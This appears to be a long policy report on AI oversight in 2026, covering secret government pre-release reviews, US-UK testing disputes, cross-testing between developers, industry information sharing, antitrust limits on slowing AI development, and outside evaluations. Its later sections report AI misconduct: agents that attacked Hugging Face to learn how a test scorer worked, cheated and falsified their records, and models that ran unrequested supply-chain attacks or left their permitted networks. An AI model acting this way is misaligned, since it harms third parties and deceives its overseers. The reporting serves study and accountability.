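The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the work they do. The order has no such criteria. A bank or power company that gets a powerful model early can find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have the same tool. Those left out have to wait, so applicants should at least know what would qualify them.

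### A framework that outsiders cannot read

White House officials finished the AI framework by the beginning of August. On 4 August they briefed a handful of technology companies and told them the text would stay private, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it. Companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

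The text was still unpublished in September. CBS News noted that neither the administration nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is publicly known only because Sam Altman mentioned it. He called the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains why in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight by Congress or the public. The order's ban on compulsory licences answers part of this argument, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework respects the ban in practice.

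The two sides agreed in September on a narrower request. The government then refused to produce the documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and its list of withheld documents.

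| Records withheld | Dates | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal or privileged advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, including the legal authority for the framework | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal or privileged advice |
| 28 messages that tell developers which trusted partners may have a covered model early | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

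The earliest message on the list predates the finished framework by about five weeks, so officials were already clearing trusted partners in June. By 17 September, these clearances had produced 28 messages. The process seems to have been working, at least for the companies taking part, but we can't tell from message titles alone whether any review led a developer to change a model.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of 6 November, and the text had not come out by then.

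Some of this secrecy has a reasonable defence. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both cyberattacks and defences, so a government would want to keep it secret anyway. The test questions also have to stay secret, as other evaluators' do. Publishing the exact threshold might tempt a developer to release a model that scores just below it.

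None of this justifies hiding the whole text. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that the government could withhold specific details and still publish its definitions and general criteria. It adds that secrecy lets people suspect favouritism when a model passes and political motives when one doesn't. The Biden-era agreements also kept test details private, but their announcement explained what the parties had agreed to do.

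If the head start is the real purpose, the reviews mainly help the government, and the public shouldn't treat them as a safety check. Customers could then learn very little about Astra's safety from Altman's remark about a productive review.

### Tester, customer and opponent at once

Governments also buy and use AI. The June order directs officials to help federal agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators get cyber-defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. Governments can also penalize developers. Anthropic has dealt with the US government in all these roles within a single year, often with the same departments.

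| Role | Who holds it | What it wants from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The Commerce Department's testing centre, and the NSA within the War Department | Early access and candour about a model's weaknesses |
| Customer | Federal agencies, including the military | Capable models with few limits on their use |
| Opponent | The Pentagon in a legal dispute, and the Commerce Department through export controls | Concessions, or protection against a danger it sees |

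The dispute with the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, concerned the government's role as a customer. Allen writes that the administration retaliated against AI companies for "holding red lines" on how customers may use their technology, and links to coverage of Anthropic's lawsuit over its treatment as a supply-chain risk, a supplier whose products might endanger government systems. Protect Democracy is suing the administration, so this is an opponent's account of the government's motives. But whoever was right, the government's roles overlap, because under the June order an agency of the department that Anthropic sued decides whether Anthropic's next model is covered.

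Commerce's roles also overlap. In June 2026 the department put export controls on Anthropic. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard describes the measure as a block on releasing the company's latest models to any foreign national. Politico reported that Fall, then head of the testing centre, discussed with senior Anthropic executives how to restore access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A company in that position has good reason to please the testing centre's director and to be careful about what his staff might find.

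The earlier single-developer model can show both effects. In that model, taking part was worth 10 to the developer and a damaging finding meant a loss of 40, so shallow access had a net value of 6 and deep access −2. Suppose the developer now fears that officials will use a finding against it in a contract dispute or an export decision, which raises the loss to 60. Shallow access is then worth 10 − (0.1 × 60) = 4, and deep access 10 − (0.3 × 60) = −8. The developer still signs, but deep access is even less attractive.

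Suppose instead that the loss stays at 40 and taking part also wins government contracts worth 20. Shallow access is then worth 26 and deep access 18. The developer would accept either but still prefers shallow access. So a government that is also a large customer can attract developers to a testing programme more easily than it can persuade them to grant deep access.

A rule could let testers tell the officials who buy models or control exports about dangers above an agreed level, while keeping everything else they learned about the company out of contract talks and lawsuits. This could work better than banning all sharing with those officials, which would defeat the purpose of testing, since a government that finds a serious danger should be able to restrict the model. Anthropic would still have to trust officials to keep to the rule, which would be hard because it has recently been in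 court with one of them.

Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the June controls were a sensible response to dangerous models or a way of putting pressure on a troublesome supplier.

### Americans first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and the London newspaper City AM covered it on 25 September (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

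According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross runs this office, which refused to release the framework. A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and said one reason was that the developers are American companies.

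A country has some reason to repair its own systems before giving other governments access to a model that is good at hacking. The model can find weaknesses that nobody knew about, and each extra government with access is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If both governments test at once, they may find more of the faults, and a software company's repair normally protects customers in both countries.

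The government that tests second may also get no time to test at all. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before release. If both governments start immediately, each has 40 days, but if the Americans take the first 30, the British have 10. If the developer finishes only 30 days before release, the British have none, even though the White House has never told the developer to exclude them.

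Anthropic did not give the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. It told Politico that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and did not mention Washington's request, but Mint says the company appears to have complied with it. The export controls in June may also have made Anthropic more cautious, since Britain's testers are foreign nationals. The request had no legal force, but few companies would ignore one from a government that had blocked their models three months earlier.

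The British institute could still get a model in time to test it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, but said it had tested OpenAI's Astra before release. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the US government, so evidently both governments can review a model before launch.

The episode was public for less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position. American developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so there is no official public explanation for the change.

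The reversal allows developers to share their models but doesn't require them to, so it is still unclear whether British testers will receive Mythos 5.1 or the models after it. Britain also remains exposed to another reversal, a risk close to the abandonment that Snyder found military allies feared. The institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, yet one request from Washington put its supply of models in doubt. More money can't fix this, because the companies whose models it most needs to test are in another country.

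### The international network

Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and they could use it to work out such problems together. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it in 2026.

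The longer name reflects narrower work. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network now concentrates on the science of testing. Members met in San Diego in 2025 to compare methods and talk to researchers and companies. They agreed, among other things, that evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before designing it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
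- state how uncertain the results are;
- check how a model performs in different languages, because its safeguards may be weaker in some;
- make the main findings understandable to people who are not specialists.

Agreement on methods is useful because institutes that test the same ability in the same way can rely on each other's results instead of asking the developer for another round of testing. That would address Nick Clegg's complaint about testing in every jurisdiction. Shared methods would also let the smaller members use a tested method without developing their own.

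Members have not agreed on what evaluators should share and what they should keep secret, or on how flexible a standard report should be. They also haven't settled how to test whole AI systems, which include the tools and software around a model. The disagreement over secrecy matters most for cooperation between governments, because an institute can't rely on a partner's result if the partner won't explain how it got it.

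The network's principles don't bind its members either. They call for repeatable tests and readable findings. The United States is a member, but its centre has stopped publishing reports and its main cyber benchmark is classified. Secrecy may be justified for some of that work, but the network can't require a member to justify it.

Membership also doesn't bring access to models. The areas of agreement listed by the British institute all concern how to test, and each government still has to obtain models from the developers itself. The American government asked companies to keep models from Britain, a fellow member, and it decided when to stop. Britain plans to turn the shared principles into more detailed guidance later in 2026, which will help most in countries that already have models to test.

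## Safety cooperation between competing developers

Developers can test each other's models and warn each other about attacks without waiting for a government or an external evaluator. A rival has expertise and computing power that most evaluators lack, and it doesn't need the other company's goodwill to stay in business. However, it could gain from that company's failures and secrets. Rivals have cooperated on models already on sale and on attacks that threaten all of them, but they have not publicly agreed to develop AI more slowly.

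### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and a parallel post by OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's.

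| Tester | Models tested | Main subjects | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Helping with misuse, flattering users, self-preservation, and sabotage that escapes monitoring | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests |
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Following the right instructions when they conflict, resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), inventing facts, and scheming | Claude handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, it refused to answer as much as 70% of the time |

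Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have interfered with the other's tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves rather than to products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra filters.

The most serious findings were that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, under permissive instructions from Anthropic's testers, helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials, make bombs and plan attacks on sporting events. The models usually complied with a simple, direct request.

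Both companies also reported results that favoured their rival, which makes the exercise more credible. Anthropic found that every model it studied, including its own, had some tendency to flatter users, except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that Claude slightly outperformed o3 when a user's request conflicted with the model's standing instructions.

Anthropic's comparison of its Claude models with OpenAI's models was uneven. Anthropic used Claude to score the conversations, although the scorer usually couldn't see which model it was judging. Its testing software suited Claude better, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't run tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. Both companies tested only models that had already been released, so the results came too late to affect those release decisions.

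It is hard to tell whether the exercise made later models safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it launched in early August, was better on misuse and flattery. But it credited part of the improvement to a new training method and wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on.

The reports left open whether the companies would repeat the exercise. OpenAI thought standard testing tools would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organizing and requires expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials could work on a larger scale. It isn't clear whether the companies have tested each other's models again.

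### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's commercial access

Between the tests and their publication, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude through its API, which lets outside software use the model. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 1 August. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had violated its terms by using its coding tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

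Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and requests involving self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The exception is hard to apply because a developer could use the same comparison to fix a dangerous weakness or to build a more competitive product, and the company supplying the model can't easily tell which.

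The dispute did not stop the companies from publishing their joint work 26 days later, so rivals can evidently cooperate on safety during a commercial quarrel. But either company would probably have been less willing to grant access to an unreleased model at that time.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is a more permanent arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. xAI is not a member. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out:

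- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as the identity or methods of someone trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to act autonomously.

A member may use what it learns only for safety and security, in nine listed ways that include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. These limits protect a company that shares a warning, since rivals can't legitimately use it to improve their products in other ways. They also keep the agreement narrow. The flattery that Anthropic found in OpenAI's models, for example, doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

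The Frontier Model Forum says the agreement works. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this supported their efforts to make models safer. By May the Forum was claiming "concrete" improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of warnings shared, names a company that acted on one, or describes a fix. Outsiders can't tell whether all six members share information or some only receive it.

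Much of this secrecy is necessary, because attackers can use a published jailbreak. But the Forum could publish yearly totals for each category, and the number of warnings that led to a repair, without helping attackers. Its draft severity scale, released in November 2026, could make such totals more informative. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how much ability it adds, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

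Regulators may not learn what members tell each other either. The Forum argues that sharing a warning should not trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. That is probably true, but without that duty, six companies could know about a danger before any official does. It is not public whether members shared any warning through the Forum's private channel before OpenAI disclosed its July 2026 incident.

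The best-known example of information sharing also protected the members' businesses. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. Meserole told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that distillation is a security threat because copies can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. As the Forum's director, he has good reason to emphasise safety, but copying also takes customers from the members. Rivals will probably share most readily when a warning protects both safety and their own business.

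### What antitrust law restricts

Bloomberg also reported that the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share. Antitrust (or competition) law prohibits rivals from agreeing not to compete. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between separate companies, so a developer that slows down on its own does not breach it.

According to Lawfare, courts treat plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", so a good motive is no defence. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

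Safety agreements between competitors can be hard to defend under antitrust law because a benefit to safety may not count as a benefit to competition. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected that defence. Two AI developers could defend a common safety test by showing that it helps customers compare products, but they would find it harder to defend a joint delay whose main benefit is a lower risk of disaster for everyone.

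The table gives a rough ranking of the risk under US law.

| What rivals share or agree | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, signs of an attack and defences | Low | It is technical information that reveals little about business plans |
| Safety tests of models already on sale | Probably low | Each company can still decide what to build and when to release it |
| Unreleased models and private safety research | Uncertain | A rival may learn what is coming and change its own plans |
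| Prices, costs, customers, output or strategic plans | High | Companies can use the information to avoid competing |
| A joint limit on abilities or a joint delay | Highest | A court could see it as an agreement to restrict output or innovation |

The low rating for technical warnings rests mainly on a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies thought properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

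European Union law probably produces a similar ranking. Its main prohibition, Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a senior EU official discussing pricing algorithms said that regulators need not prove a formal agreement, because an exchange of information can be enough. Rival developers that told each other their release dates could therefore be at legal risk even if they promised nothing. The treaty does allow cooperation that brings technical progress if consumers share the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains.

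Lawful and unlawful cooperation between competitors can be closely related. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to their work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Similarly, AI developers could probably agree legally on a common way to measure a danger, but not on limiting their safety efforts to the legal minimum.

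### A real obstacle for some plans and an excuse for others

The uncertainty has a real basis, since several accounts describe a gap in official guidance. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026) notes that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement only in February 2026. Older "safety zones", which described conduct the agencies were unlikely to challenge, are also gone, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*.

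Antitrust law doesn't explain why rival developers do so little joint testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum has built a system for sharing information that it says complies with that law. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

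Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing statutes offer only partial protection. One such statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages. But the Act protects companies that do research together, and a slowdown would mostly require them to do less research.

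A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. ProMarket notes that the department issued several during the Covid-19 pandemic to medical suppliers that wanted to work together on protective equipment and medicines. A letter doesn't rule out later enforcement or private lawsuits, but it makes federal action much less likely. A developer that sincerely believes antitrust law is blocking a safety project could apply for one. If it never does, it may be using the law as an excuse.

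### Did anyone get clearance in 2026?

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had publicly asked for less, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The difference matters because companies can already hold many of those conversations but most need protection for a slowdown.

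The response in Washington was mostly hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work, but promised a meeting to any developer with a concern. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance.

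Outside experts largely agree with Woodward. Most of those the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or review letters. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies from the agencies. As of early December, no exemption, review letter or other formal clearance for AI safety cooperation appears to have become public.

### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The letter did not commit any employer to slowing down.

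Amodei went further on 12 September with a plan that calls first for embedded evaluators, then for coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and then for international cooperation. He argued that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and that safety research could not keep pace. He also cited the Hugging Face incident. According to Holland & Knight, he wanted developers to take enough time to test and safeguard their most capable models before releasing them or using them to train new ones, but not to stop development.

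Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call the same day, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay of a model. A company can delay a model alone without an antitrust problem, but it alone is at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on.

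Smaller competitors had a different objection. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could protect the leaders' position if it also bound the companies trying to catch up. An agreement that applied only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, though it would begin to bind challengers just as they caught up.

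By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The allegation is unproven, and public support for a slowdown doesn't prove that the companies agreed to one. But the case gives their lawyers a reason to keep future talks narrow, whatever federal officials say.

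The US government has not backed a slowdown, but according to thezvi's *AI #188*, the White House Accord of 29 September let developers meet and agree on safety standards. Such political support makes a federal case over those meetings less likely, but it is not a statutory exemption, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

By early December 2026, the accord's signatories had agreed to develop standards together. Lehane had said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Neither these arrangements, the accord's deadlines nor the embedded evaluators' terms publicly limit how fast a company may train a model or when it may release one. A pacing agreement would also need a way to detect breaches quickly, because quick detection sustains cooperation in a repeated game. No published agreement specifies what the companies would slow, by how much,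 or who would check.

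## Partnerships that produced results

Outside testers have found faults in AI models, and developers have acted on some of them. The best-documented cases fall into five groups, each involving METR or one of the two government institutes. Much of the evidence comes from the partners themselves.

### The US centre's 40 evaluations

The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but little is public about their effects. NIST counts tests before and after release together, so outsiders can't tell how many finished in time to influence a launch. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the centre convenes. So the findings seem to reach officials beyond the Commerce Department.

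NIST's announcement doesn't name any product that a developer improved as a result. Because the centre has stopped publishing its research, the best-known repair still dates from the summer of 2025.

### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025

That repair fixed the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the centre early access to the product, and testing continued after the launch. According to OpenAI, its engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The centre's staff got past those protections by also hijacking the AI agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

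OpenAI let British testers try unreleased versions of the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. The company says the testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes.

Anthropic gave a similar account in September 2025. Both institutes had tested successive versions of the filters on its Claude models. One attack they found led Anthropic to redesign the filters, because blocking that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness.

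These are the clearest examples of outside testing making a product safer, though both companies described the work after fixing the problems, when it reflected well on them.

### Britain's test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, UK AISI tested it with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. On 28 September UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that many other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

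But Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Astra's system card, the technical document OpenAI published with the model, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. The British test was valuable because it covered a setting in which Astra did worse.

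OpenAI also published unfavourable outside results, but not prominently. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the system card describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities, while the launch announcement omits these findings. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize the findings, but readers can compare the two documents.

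OpenAI released Astra and does not appear to have named any change it made because of the British finding. UK AISI switched off filters that might have blocked some of the attacks, so the 29.2 per cent rate doesn't apply directly to the product customers use.

UK AISI has also had to improve its own testing. In an exercise that OpenAI describes, the testers gave models live internet access to make conditions realistic, and some models went beyond the simulated networks they were allowed to attack. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the remaining work.

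### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR checks the arguments. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), considered whether models already in use might, on their own initiative, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

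METR began its review in August 2025. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including the passages it planned to redact, along with a draft internal review and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic also responded to a list of assumptions that METR wanted it to confirm.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how one of those responses changed the report. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought. Training that penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out, so anyone monitoring its reasoning would miss them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

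This is strong evidence that the review was useful, because METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a belief about its own models. Anthropic also dealt with many of METR's other objections. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. However, METR had limited means of checking Anthropic's answers. Anthropic let it interview employees who had not seen those answers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published.

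METR also assessed the redactions. It asked what kind of material Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the removals struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. In 2025 it found them small and justified on balance. In March 2026 it examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It thought that publishing those passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and added little to the public's understanding, although part of one could have been public. Readers still can't see the passages, but they know that an outsider has read them and what it concluded. Other developers could copy this practice with little effort.

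The reviews became more critical in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but objected to the evidence. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first given more positive answers and changed them after the company followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured these employees. Anthropic revised other parts of the report in response to METR's comments, which led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones.

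In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

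The terms improved over the same period. In March Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, and METR wrote that it hoped to limit such control to redactions. By October METR had terms much like this, as well as employee-like access. The critical review in May evidently did not end the relationship. But METR had accepted Anthropic's main conclusion every time, so we don't know how the company would respond if METR rejected one.

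METR also reports that its exercises on the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered new vulnerabilities.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of an AI incident. It presents the findings of two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

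On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

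The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They also received the agents' messages and transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. They could not run new tests on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The investigators gained more access because they could show that what they had was insufficient. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts. The investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and found that most of the activity related to the attack was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of that activity. It then invited the team back and provided more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.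 These covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the agents' main message board.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through this board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and some couldn't complete their tasks in the permitted way. They looked for ways to cheat, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The larger set of transcripts also showed that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

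OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could redact any information that was not yet public, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the explanation of how the main model was trained and used. After further comments from OpenAI, the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

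METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report points out. It also admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its judgement while drafting and editing. The factual findings still look solid, since many are embarrassing for OpenAI, but the tone is a less reliable guide to how worried the investigators were.

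It is harder to show that the investigation changed OpenAI's conduct. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's account of Astra's development, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. METR's report came out on 26 August, but OpenAI had seen drafts earlier that month. The drafts may have influenced these decisions, though neither has a clear public link to the investigators' findings. METR says the investigation informed OpenAI's own report on the incident. The investigation's most certain result is a fuller public record than OpenAI would probably have produced alone.

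### What the successful cases have in common

The table compares the five groups with two attempts by Britain to test models that stalled.

| Case | Narrow scope | Existing relationship | Fixable without delaying a release | Benefit to the developer | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre's evaluations | Unclear | Yes, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Not public | Better standing with the government | None known |
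| Repairs in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safer products | None known, but the companies published |
| UK AISI's test of Astra | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Early warning of a fault | UK AISI published, on terms that are not public |
| METR's reviews at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, by correcting the report | Outside support for its conclusions | Subject to a veto in March 2026 |
| Hugging Face investigation | Yes | Yes | No release depended on it | A more credible account of the incident | Yes, with redactions |
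| Stalled: British access in early 2024 | No | Little | No finding | Already had credit for the pledge | No known terms |
| Stalled: British access to Claude Mythos 5.1 | Unclear | Yes | No finding | Outweighed by pressure from Washington | Unclear |

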